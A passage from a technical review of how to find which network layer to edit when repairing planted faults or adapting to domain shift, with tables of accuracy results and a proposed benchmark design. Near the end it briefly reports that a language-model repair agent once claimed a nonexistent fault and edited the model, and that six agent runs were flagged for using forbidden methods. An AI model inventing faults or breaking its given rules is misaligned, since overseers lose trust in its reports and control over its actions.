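Tuning the third block beat tuning the last layer by 13.5 points, far more than the variation between runs. Its 3.2-point lead over the fourth block is less certain. Living-17 with CLIP is therefore a good test of whether a method can avoid both ends of the network, but a weaker test of whether it picks exactly the right block.

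The CLIP result also suggests why the choice of strategy mattered little for the ResNet-50 on the same dataset. Living-17 is drawn from ImageNet, so that network's pretraining data already included the "new" animals. A feature-level shift should use kinds of objects that the pretraining data did not include, or at least did not label.

### Corruptions that separate the first layer from the last

The layer-by-layer results for input-level shifts come from a test without labels. For each test image, Lee and colleagues created altered copies and adjusted the weights to make the average prediction over the copies more confident. They kept these adjustments from one image to the next. The table shows the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on six of the ten corruptions tested.

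| Corruption | Not adapted | First layer adapted | Last layer adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 51.6 | 68.1 | 51.6 |
| Shot noise | 55.2 | 71.1 | 55.2 |
| Frost | 66.9 | 76.2 | 66.9 |
| Defocus | 75.9 | 82.2 | 75.9 |
| Snow | 75.9 | 79.3 | 75.9 |
| Brightness | 85.9 | 86.7 | 86.0 |

The choice of corruption matters as much as the type of shift. The two layers differ by about 16 points under noise but by less than one under a change in brightness, partly because the network already handles brightness changes well. Averaging over all the corruptions would hide this difference, so a benchmark should select the noise corruptions and report them separately.

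The comparison may be unfair to the last layer, because the learning rates may have been too low to change it much. Tuning that layer hardly affected accuracy, but the experimenters tried no learning rate above 0.005 here. In the tests with labels, they tried rates of up to 0.1 for the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network.

On ImageNet-C, with the same procedure but a different transformer, adapting the first block raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%, while adapting the last layer left it at 46.5%. This 2.5-point difference makes it hard to distinguish a good locator from a mediocre one. Adapting every layer reduced accuracy to 1.8%, because errors accumulated from image to image.

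### Hospital scanners and satellite images

Experimenters constructed the seven shifts above, so Lee and colleagues also tested two that arose naturally. Camelyon17 consists of medical images from five hospitals, and the images look different because the hospitals' equipment and processing differ. FMoW is the satellite dataset mentioned earlier, and its target images are from Africa. They regard Camelyon17 as close to an input-level shift and FMoW as close to a feature-level shift, since the shape and spacing of buildings vary between regions.

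Both networks started as CLIP models, which have some of the broadest pretraining among image networks. After training on the source data, the Camelyon17 network was tuned on only 100 target images and the FMoW network on only 62, one per class. The embedding in the table is the first layer, which turns small patches of the image into vectors. SGD is a training algorithm that uses the same learning rate for every weight, while AdamW is one that adapts the step size for each. The last column is for a larger CLIP model.

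| Part tuned | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW | FMoW, AdamW, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| Embedding | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 | 50.1 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 51.6 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 52.4 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 52.3 |
| Whole network | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 | 52.9 |

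With SGD, tuning the embedding worked best on Camelyon17. It beat tuning the last layer by 5.5 points, about six standard errors, and tuning the first three blocks, the runner-up, by 3.1 points. Broad pretraining therefore does not remove every fault in the early layers.

The AdamW results limit that conclusion, because the network trained with AdamW already scored 96.2% without tuning and editing the embedding added only 0.7 points. Most of the early fault therefore came from how the network was trained on the source hospitals, not simply from the difference between scanners. One could test this by putting CLIP's original embedding back into the network trained with SGD and measuring how much accuracy returns.

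A different depth worked best on FMoW. With SGD, tuning the last three blocks beat tuning the embedding by 8.9 points and tuning the last layer by 8.0. The second lead is only 2.3 standard errors because the last layer's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 5.5). In the larger model, all the late options and the whole network were within 0.6 points of one another.

Whether the two datasets can test a locator depends on the training algorithm. With SGD, tuning the best part of the network for each dataset gives an average accuracy of 70.3%, while the best fixed rule, always tuning the last three blocks, gives 66.2%. A perfect locator could therefore gain about four points. With AdamW and the same size of model, the averages are 71.5% and 71.35%, so a perfect locator could gain only 0.15 points, which is too little for the pair to test one. A benchmark has to specify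 the training procedure as well as the data, and its designers have to measure the possible gain again whenever the procedure changes.

### Choosing layers by relative gradient norm

Lee and colleagues tested a cheaper alternative to best-layer search, based on the relative gradient norm. For each set of weights θ with gradient g on the target images, they calculated

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A high value means that the target images call for a large change relative to the size of the weights. Suppose one layer has a gradient of length 0.2 and weights of length 10, and another has a gradient of length 0.1 and weights of length 1. Their values are 0.02 and 0.1, so the second layer ranks higher although its gradient is smaller.

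At the start of each pass through the data, the method scales the values to between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate by its scaled value, rather than picking a single layer. Layers with low values hardly change. The procedure takes one tuning run.

Averaged over the seven constructed shifts, tuning by relative gradient norm reached 80.7%. Tuning the whole network equally reached 79.8% and best-layer search 82.7%, so the method closed about 29% of the gap between them. It came closest to best-layer search on the input-level and feature-level shifts. It helped least when the last layer was the right choice. On Waterbirds and CelebA it did no better than ordinary tuning of the whole network, and on CIFAR-Flip it gained 1.8 of a possible 7.9 points.

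The method did much better on CIFAR-10 networks with noise planted in one part. It averaged 92.5%, about the same as always tuning the noisy part, and gave that part higher learning rates than the rest. A benchmark made only of such faults would make the method look nearly perfect. An alternative that freezes layers whose gradients disagree between images did worse overall and scored 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip, so gradient-based criteria don't all carry the same information.

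### PACS as a test of depth

The right depth to edit is hard to predict for the sketches in PACS, even though they look like an input-level shift. A sketch leaves out colour and texture, and no change to the first layer can bring them back. The network may have to rely more on shape, which depends on later features as well.

The repairs by Ropinski and Kranz are poor evidence about how deep an edit a domain shift needs. Their language-model agents fixed errors on sketches with edits almost entirely in the last layer, and net scores were 0.72 to 0.82 in classifiers with standard training. But those classifiers had trained on some sketches and had already learned features for them, so the errors came from a weak group within familiar data rather than a new domain. A test of depth should withhold all sketches until after training.

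In *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024) used PACS and three similar datasets. They trained networks on all but one domain of a dataset, withholding each domain in turn, then adapted the networks to the withheld domain without labels. In a ResNet-18, they also adapted each of the four blocks separately. The best block to adapt differed between domains of the same dataset, so a single dataset can give a benchmark shifts that call for edits at different depths.

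The best block to edit also depended on the loss. For the same domain, it could change when the experimenters switched from a loss that treats the network's own predictions as labels to another loss, SHOT. The best depth therefore depends on the editing method as well as the shift, so a benchmark has to find the best layer separately for each method.

Sahoo and colleagues selected the shifts on which the blocks differed most. On these shifts, accuracy averaged 64.1% with the best block for each shift, 53.1% with a random block, and 43.5% with the worst. These differences overstate what to expect from an ordinary shift, because the shifts were chosen for them. Without labels, a misleading loss can also damage a block and make it rank low, even if a good edit to that block would have worked.

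Their own method, GALA, selects the layer whose latest update aligns most closely with its updates so far. It reached 59.4% on the selected shifts without using labels. Its lead on PACS as a whole was small. Across two architectures and both losses, the best method of choosing layers beat adapting all layers by 0.6 to 2.7 points, and some of the standard deviations were as large.

In the same comparison, choosing layers by relative gradient norm beat adapting every layer in all four combinations of architecture and loss, averaged over the four datasets, but did worse than leaving the network unchanged in three of them. A layer score that works with labelled target images may not work with unlabelled ones.

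PACS could still become a useful setting, but someone would have to train a network on photographs, paintings and cartoons, tune each block separately on labelled sketches, and report the results for sketches alone.

### Medical scanners and other sensors

Brain scans provide stronger evidence for editing early layers. In *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones*, Shirokikh, Zakazov and colleagues (2020) used MRI scans from machines by three manufacturers, each at two magnetic field strengths. They trained a U-Net to outline the brain, using scans from one of these six domains, and tested it on the other five. A U-Net shrinks an image and then enlarges it again to label every pixel.

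Surface Dice measures how closely the predicted outline matches the true one, with 1 for a perfect match. It was 0.85 to 0.89 on scans from the training domain but fell as low as 0.09 on scans from another. Shirokikh and colleagues then tuned the first three layers, the last three or the whole network on labelled slices from the new scanner. They measured how much each option recovered, using a network trained on the new scanner's images as the reference.

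Tuning the first layers beat tuning the last ones in almost all set-ups, and beat tuning the whole network when labelled slices were very scarce. The labelled data ranged from three full scans down to one in every 48 slices of a single scan. The first and last layers had equal numbers of filters of the same size, so the result can't be due to the early layers having more weights. Few other comparisons of layers control for this. The blocks of a ResNet, for example, differ greatly in size.

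A benchmark should use pairs of scanners with large losses, such as the one where the score fell to 0.09. By contrast, a network trained on General Electric scans at the lower field strength scored 0.87 on Philips scans at that strength, and the network trained on those Philips scans scored 0.89. With only 0.02 to regain, the measured recovery would mostly be noise.

Shirokikh and colleagues trained their networks directly on the scans, so the results don't show whether broad pretraining would have removed the advantage of early edits. One of the most widely used approaches still starts with the late layers and gradually adds earlier ones, according to the survey *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), which also warns that freezing early layers may limit adaptation to large shifts. Repeating the MRI comparison with a broadly pretrained network would test both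 points.

A change of camera should also favour editing the first layer, because a new sensor mixes the colours differently. If the new camera changes a pixel's colours from x to Mx, where M is an invertible matrix, a first-layer filter with weights w gives the same output as before once its weights are changed to wM⁻¹. Suppose the new sensor reports red as 0.8 times the true red plus 0.2 times the true green, and leaves green unchanged. A filter with weights (1, 2) for red and green then needs (1.25, 1.75). For a pixel with red 0.5 and green 1, the original filter gives 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5 with the old camera. The new camera reports red as 0.6, and the edited filter gives 1.25 × 0.6 + 1.75 × 1 = 2.5 again.

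Unlike a rotation, this change affects each pixel separately, so a convolutional layer can undo it. A designer could therefore simulate different cameras, knowing that an edit to the first layer can correct for them. Real sensors also add noise and cut off very bright values, and no edit can fully recover the lost information, so the benchmark should also include photographs of the same scenes from real cameras.

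### Separating the shift from the dataset and the pretraining

In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the type of shift varied along with other factors that could also affect which layer is best to tune. Both feature-level shifts used ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s, and both natural shifts used CLIP. The datasets, the numbers of classes and the numbers of tuning images also differed. The middle block might have been best for Entity-30 because of the model's pretraining or the dataset's classes, and not only because the objects had changed.

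The cleanest comparison in that study is between CIFAR-C and CIFAR-Flip. Both started from the same CIFAR-10 network, with no separate pretraining, and used images from the same ten classes. The first block was the best part to edit when the images were corrupted, and the last layer was best when the labels were reversed. The type of shift alone can therefore change which layer is best to edit, at least in this small network.

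In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) changed the shift while keeping the tasks and models fixed. They studied five models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. These models have an image encoder, a language-processing part and an action head, which produces the robot's movements. They changed the images' appearance, the objects, the surrounding clutter and the wording of the instructions separately, then all four together.

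For each shift, they tuned one part at a time until training converged, and measured how far its weights moved relative to their original size. The image encoder moved most when the appearance changed, and the language part moved most when the instructions were reworded. New objects mainly affected the image encoder and the action head. For each shift, the same type of part moved most in all five models, and the results were the same on a second set of robot tasks for all 25 combinations of model and shift.

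This is good evidence that the shift itself matters, with two qualifications. First, a large part can move a lot while compensating for an error elsewhere, so weight movement is not the same as repair success. Syed and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that movement and regained success ranked the parts similarly, with a median correlation of 0.87. Second, the parts are not simply early or late. New wording changes the input but enters through the language part, so an "input-level" shift in a network with several inputs calls for an edit wherever the changed input arrives.

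Natural shifts may change several things at once, as the combined shift does. On the combined shift, allocating all the trainable weights to the part that moved most raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 23.4% to 56.1%. Dividing the same number of weights evenly among the parts gave 62.4%, and dividing them by how much each part was predicted to need to move gave 73.4%. The three methods ranked in the same order in the other four models. A locator that has to name a single component can't do well on such a shift, even with perfect knowledge of the network. Benchmarks for single components should therefore exclude mixed shifts or score them separately.

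*How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) uses the depth of fine-tuning as "a probe of the shift's nature" in networks that approximate physical simulations. This can be informative, but a benchmark becomes circular if its designers use the best layer to classify the shift and then count the result as confirmation that the type of shift predicts the layer. FMoW shows the difficulty, because its shift seems to be in the features, which would suggest tuning the middle of the network, yet tuning the last three blocks worked best. Designers should record the expected depth before they tune anything, and keep the cases where the expectation turns out to be wrong.

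An experimenter could separate the causes by applying all three types of shift to the same dataset and repeating the comparison with narrow and broad pretraining. Until someone does, the depths in the next table are the best guesses available. The evidence comes from Lee and colleagues unless the table names another study.

| Setting | Expected depth | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
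| CIFAR-C, noise | First block | Gaussian noise without labels: 68.1% for the first layer, 51.6% for the last | No pretraining; the last layer's learning rate may have been too low |
| ImageNet-C | First block | Without labels: 49.0% for the first block, 46.5% for the last layer | Small difference |
| MRI scanners | First layers | Shirokikh and colleagues: first layers beat last layers of equal size in almost all set-ups | No broad pretraining; some pairs of scanners differ little |
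| Camelyon17 | Embedding | With SGD: 95.6%, against 90.1% for the last layer | Lead over the last layer falls to 0.2 points with AdamW |
| Living-17 with CLIP | Third of four blocks | 86.1%, against 72.6% for the last layer | Fourth block is only 3.2 points behind |
| Entity-30 | Middle block | Best-layer search 81.2%, whole network 79.3% | Pretraining on ImageNet covered the target objects |
| FMoW | Last three blocks | With SGD: 44.9%, against 36.0% for the embedding | Late options are nearly equal in a larger model |
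| CIFAR-Flip | Last layer | Best-layer search 93.8%, whole network 85.9% | Artificial change of labels |
| Waterbirds and CelebA | Last layer | Best-layer search leads the whole network by 1.9 and 4.0 points | Those leads don't show how far other single layers fall behind |
| PACS sketches | Uncertain | Sahoo and colleagues: the best block varies with the domain and the loss | No labelled comparison of blocks on withheld sketches |
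| New camera | First layer | An invertible colour change has an exact first-layer cure | Calculation only; real sensors also lose information |
| Robot models | The part that receives the changed input | Syed and colleagues: same pattern in five models | Measured mainly by weight movement; fails for combined shifts |

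## Controls, sample size and the assembled test

Even when faults are planted in known places, a method can earn a high repair score without locating them. A control is a simpler procedure, run on the same networks with the same images, that shows how high the score can go without locating anything. Fault-free networks are another kind of control, since a method should leave them unchanged.

| Control | How it works | False conclusion it prevents |
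|---|---|---|
| Always edit the last layer | One repair per network, no search | The search helped, when a late edit does as well |
| Edit a random layer | Average score from editing each layer | The choice of layer mattered, when almost any layer works |
| Best-layer search | Edit every layer, keep the best on held-out images | A small gain means a poor search, when no layer could have gained more |
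| Full fine-tuning | Retrain every weight on the images the method received | The repair required a targeted edit, when ordinary training does as well |
| Re-estimated normalisation statistics | Replace the stored means and variances with those measured on the new images | The edit removed the fault, when new statistics alone compensate for it |
| Script for known fault types | Try the cure for each fault on a list | The diagnosis required a general method, when a checklist is enough |
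| Fault-free models | Give the method sound networks without saying so | The method detects faults, when it edits whatever it receives |

The scores from editing each layer in turn provide the last-layer, random-layer and best-layer controls. In the planted-noise experiment by Lee and colleagues, choosing one of the four parts at random would average 60.5% accuracy, five points more than always tuning the last layer. If the last layer were the only control, even random choice would seem to have an advantage.

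Some methods work only on a layer chosen in advance. *FairFLRep* (2025), a paper on repairing unfair classifiers, describes an earlier method that scores only the weights connected to the last layer, to keep the search small. *RepTran* describes PRoViT, which edits only the final layer of a vision transformer and ensures correct answers on the images used for the repair. These methods may choose well within the last layer, but their results provide no evidence about which layer is at fault.

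A control should also change as many weights as the method it is compared with. Arachne, an older method that RepTran builds on, gives each weight two scores and selects only the weights that no other weight beats on both, so the user can't set how many it selects. On average, Arachne repaired 17.1% of the targeted errors and RepTran repaired 74.7%. Part of that difference could come from editing more weights, so the experiments also included a version of Arachne that selects a set number. RepTran still repaired more errors at every number tested.

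### Random search as a baseline

*Repairing DNN Architecture* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2023) compares random search with three tools for repairing faulty training programs. AutoTrainer monitors training for known symptoms and applies remedies from a list. HEBO and BOHB are general optimisers that use earlier trials to predict which settings to try next. Random search draws settings at random, trains a network with each and keeps the best. The benchmark had 21 planted faults and nine real ones.

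| Tool | Median recovery | Significant improvements, out of 52 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.55 | 33 |
| HEBO | 0.55 | 36 |
| BOHB | 0.45 | 35 |
| AutoTrainer | 0.18 | 27 |

The medians are for a time limit of 20 times the faulty program's training time. The counts combine three time limits and include only cases that all four tools could handle. Random search matched or beat every tool on the median but did slightly worse than the two optimisers on the count. Random search doesn't diagnose anything, and both it and the optimisers typically produced programs that differed from the faulty one in 80% to 90% of their settings.

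In 2025, Kim and colleagues added language models to the comparison. The older tools did no better than before, but GPT-4 reached a median recovery of 1.0. This is an advance in repair, but it isn't evidence that locating the fault helped. In a preliminary trial, telling the GPT models which settings were faulty hardly changed their results. Accuracy after GPT-4's repairs was also the same whichever fault the program had. It was 0.81 for all seven faults in a news classifier and 0.68 for all three in a CIFAR-10 classifier. GPT-4 most likely recommends good settings for the task, and these overwrite the fault.

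Random baselines have done much worse when the edits are to weights. RepTran beat random weight selection on all 18 of its test cases, and editing the neurons that Sun and colleagues located worked far better than editing random ones. The 2023 result therefore doesn't carry over to weight edits, but it shows why a repair tool needs to be compared with a random baseline before anyone trusts its diagnosis.

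### An agent against a script

Studies have rarely compared language-model agents that edit weights with a control method built for the same repair. Li and colleagues cite a study in which language models repaired a weight matrix after noise had overwritten a few of its rows. In Li and colleagues' own vision models, a script that sets rows of unusual size to zero recovered 94% to 100% of the loss from this kind of fault. The script might do worse on a language model, but the cited study did not compare its language models with such a script.

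After their main experiments, Li and colleagues wrote the best script they could to find and repair the faults in their segmentation and detection models. The script runs 50 unlabelled images through the model and measures how far each normalisation layer's activations deviate from the stored statistics. It flags the layers that deviate most, plus the first layer that deviates by more than twice the median. It then tries a list of repairs, such as flipping a flagged layer's kernels, exchanging two blocks or reordering the colour channels. It accepts a repair only if the score rises by at least one point on each of two sets of 100 labelled images, and it repeats the search up to three times to catch further faults.

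| Models | Repaired by script | Repaired by agent |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, five single faults | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Segmentation, three milder faults | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Segmentation, image inverted and axes in the wrong order | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Segmentation, channels shuffled and a kernel flipped | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, kernels flipped and statistics re-estimated | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
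| Detection, two faults in the output order or scale | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Detection, kernels flipped | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Detection, channels shuffled | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Detection, statistics reset | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **All known fault types** | **30 of 48** | **33 of 48** |
| **Segmentation, five unseen fault types** | **4 of 15** | **15 of 15** |

On the known fault types, the agent does better on four models and the script on one. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. So once someone knows the fault types, a checklist can do the diagnosis about as well as the agent. But Li and colleagues wrote the script knowing both the faults and the agent's solutions, so its result shows what a script could achieve, and an engineer writing one beforehand might not have matched it.

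The unseen types were a reversed sign, kernels shifted by one position, input channels in reverse order, swapped pairs of classes, and swapped scales and offsets in normalisation layers. The agent worked out a suitable check for each. For example, it noticed that the typical spatial pattern of the shifted kernels was off by one position, and it found the swapped classes by comparing the main output layer with an auxiliary one stored in the same file.

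The difference on these faults is far too large to be due to chance, but Li and colleagues chose the faults knowing that the script didn't cover them. They point out that the script could repair them if five more entries were added to its list. The result therefore shows that the agent didn't need a list, which matters when nobody knows what went wrong. Full fine-tuning did as well on exchanged normalisation parameters as on reversed signs, so repairs of these two faults provide little evidence of the value of a diagnosis. In a fairer test, people who had seen neither the script nor the agent's work would choose the new faults.

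### What the remedies do to sound models

The agent edited none of the 21 fault-free models in the study, and the script edited none of the six it received. Common remedies, by contrast, often damaged sound models:

- Re-estimating statistics, fine-tuning every weight, and adjusting the model to make its predictions more confident cost between 0.4 and 7 points in segmentation.
- Fine-tuning every weight cost between 1.9 and 13 points of accuracy in classification.
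- Re-estimating statistics cost about 26 points in detection.

A benchmark with only faulty models would hide this damage, and these remedies would look safer than they are.

Automatic repair can do harm even with a good reference. Li and colleagues gave three repair scripts the transformer's fault-free activation statistics, which had helped the agent. None of the scripts repaired any of the 12 faulty transformers. One script, which aligned each module's activations with the reference, lowered the accuracy of all three fault-free transformers by 1.1 to 1.8 points.

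Testing on sound models doesn't catch every false alarm, because an agent can also report a nonexistent fault in a faulty model. This happened in four runs, and in one of them the agent edited the model to fix the supposed fault. A grader should therefore mark each reported fault separately, as well as the overall verdict.

### Safeguards in the deployment-fault study

Li and colleagues divided their images into a labelled set, an unlabelled set and a locked test set. The agent and the controls had access to only the first two, and the researchers calculated the final scores on the test set.

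Before each round, the researchers also logged the results they expected. They list 21 predictions that were wrong, including eight where the agent did better than expected. For instance, they had predicted that it would repair 9 to 12 of the 15 models with unseen faults. A log like this makes it hard to claim afterwards that the method predicted a surprising result.

A language model may have learned about a public model's weights in training. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the segmentation model privately and shuffled its internal channels, which doesn't change its outputs. The agent repaired eight of nine faulty versions of this private model, compared with nine of nine for the public model under the same conditions. The agent can't have relied on memory of the public file to repair the private model, although it may still have used general knowledge of what such networks look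 like.

The AI coding assistant graded the diagnoses before anyone looked at the scores. As a check, a second language model graded 156 of them without seeing the scores or the first grades, and agreed on 154. The grading was therefore consistent, but people might have graded differently.

The study relied only on written rules and an audit of the transcripts to keep the agent from using forbidden methods. The audit flagged six runs as violations or doubtful cases, and leaving them out changes the total from 123 repairs in 162 runs to 120 in 158. The study also tested only one agent model, with three instances of each fault per model, so the counts for individual faults are rough.

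### How many faulty networks a test needs

A method that names one component per network is either right or wrong once per network. If its true recall is p, a test on n independently faulted networks has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). To estimate a recall of 80% to within 10 percentage points, a tester needs

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² = 61.5

or 62 networks. A margin of five points requires 246.

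Existing tests are much smaller. Yang and colleagues tested their attribution score on 12 networks, and it identified the best layer to edit in nine of them. That is a recall of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 91%.

Testing many images on one network doesn't solve this problem. More images give a more precise score for that network, but they don't show how the method would do on another network with another fault. Suppose a method names a suspect layer for each of k images from each of M networks, and the correlation between two answers from the same network is ρ. For estimating recall, these answers are worth about

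kM / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 images from one network and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1,000/500.5, or about two. No number of further images would raise it above 1/ρ, which is also two.

Counting test cases can hide the same problem. RepTran's 18 cases cover nine kinds of error on each of two datasets, all with one architecture, and they probably share two fine-tuned networks. Some cases also have very few test images. The smallest has eight, so a single image can change its repair rate by 12.5 percentage points.

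The 21 fault-free models that Li and colleagues tested also include only five distinct networks, four public ones and a private variant of one of them, tested repeatedly with different images or conditions. If the 21 were independent networks, the absence of edits would rule out a false-alarm rate above 13% with 95% confidence, but five networks provide weaker evidence.

### A proposed test

The following design is a proposal based on this evidence, not an established procedure. It tests each combination of fault depth and pretraining breadth, because both affect the score of a rule that always edits late layers.

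An experimenter trains 42 networks of one architecture on the same task, 21 after narrow pretraining and 21 after broad pretraining. The experimenter then makes four copies of each trained network, leaves one intact, and introduces a fault in an early, middle or late layer of each of the other three.

| Copies | Narrow pretraining | Broad pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Early fault | 21 | 21 |
| Middle fault | 21 | 21 |
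| Late fault | 21 | 21 |
| No fault | 21 | 21 |

Random noise is a suitable fault for this design. The experimenter should adjust its strength until accuracy falls by about the same amount at every depth, so that early faults aren't easier to find just because they do more damage. The experimenter should also choose the exact layer at random within each third of the network.

Each pretraining group has 63 faulty copies, which give a margin of error of 10 points if their results are independent. But three copies come from each trained network. If the correlation between their results is 0.1, the 63 copies are equivalent to 63/1.2, or 52.5, independent copies, and the margin grows to 11 points. At any single depth, a group has 21 copies and the margin is 17 points, which is small enough to tell a good locator from a random one but not to rank two good ones. A margin of 10 points at every depth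 would require 62 trained networks per group.

The broadly pretrained networks should start from several pretrained models. Otherwise all 21 would share one model's features, and the results may not hold for other models.

The experimenter then runs every control on the same copies, with the same images and tuning effort. To measure the gain from localisation, they should pick the best fixed layer on some of the trained networks and score it on the rest. The layer that scores best on one set of networks usually does so partly by chance, so scoring it on the same set would overstate the fixed rule's performance.

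The test can also expose the undamaged copies to domain shifts that call for edits at different depths, and score only the repair. If broad pretraining makes late edits sufficient, early edits should lose most of their advantage in the broadly pretrained group when the shift is at the input level. When noise is planted in an early layer, early edits should keep most of their advantage in both groups, because the damage came after pretraining.

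For each combination of depth and pretraining, the results should include:

- the number of trained networks, as well as the number of copies and images;
- recall, with its confidence interval and the rate expected from guessing;
- raw scores before and after the repair, recovery, and the numbers of errors corrected and caused;
- the gain from localisation and the score of every control;
- the number of sound copies that the method edited;
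- computing time, and whether the method received a clean network or other reference.

The next table shows how to read the main outcomes.

| Outcome | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The method names the faulty layer far more often than chance at every depth | It locates this kind of fault |
| It names the faulty layer only when the fault is late | It may simply favour late layers |
| It names the wrong layer but repairs the network | The edit compensates for the fault |
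| It names the right layer, but the best fixed layer does as well | Locating the fault did not improve the repair |
| It edits many sound copies | Its reports of a fault mean little |

Three results would together support a localisation claim: high recall at all three depths in both groups, a gain over the best fixed layer that exceeds its margin of error, and few or no edits to sound copies. With ten candidate layers, guessing would find six or more of 21 faults only about 1.4% of the time, so even modest recall at one depth would be informative. Editing none of the 42 sound copies would rule out a false-alarm rate above about 7%.

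If best-layer search barely beats the best fixed layer, the experimenter needs different faults or shifts before drawing any conclusion about the method's advantage.
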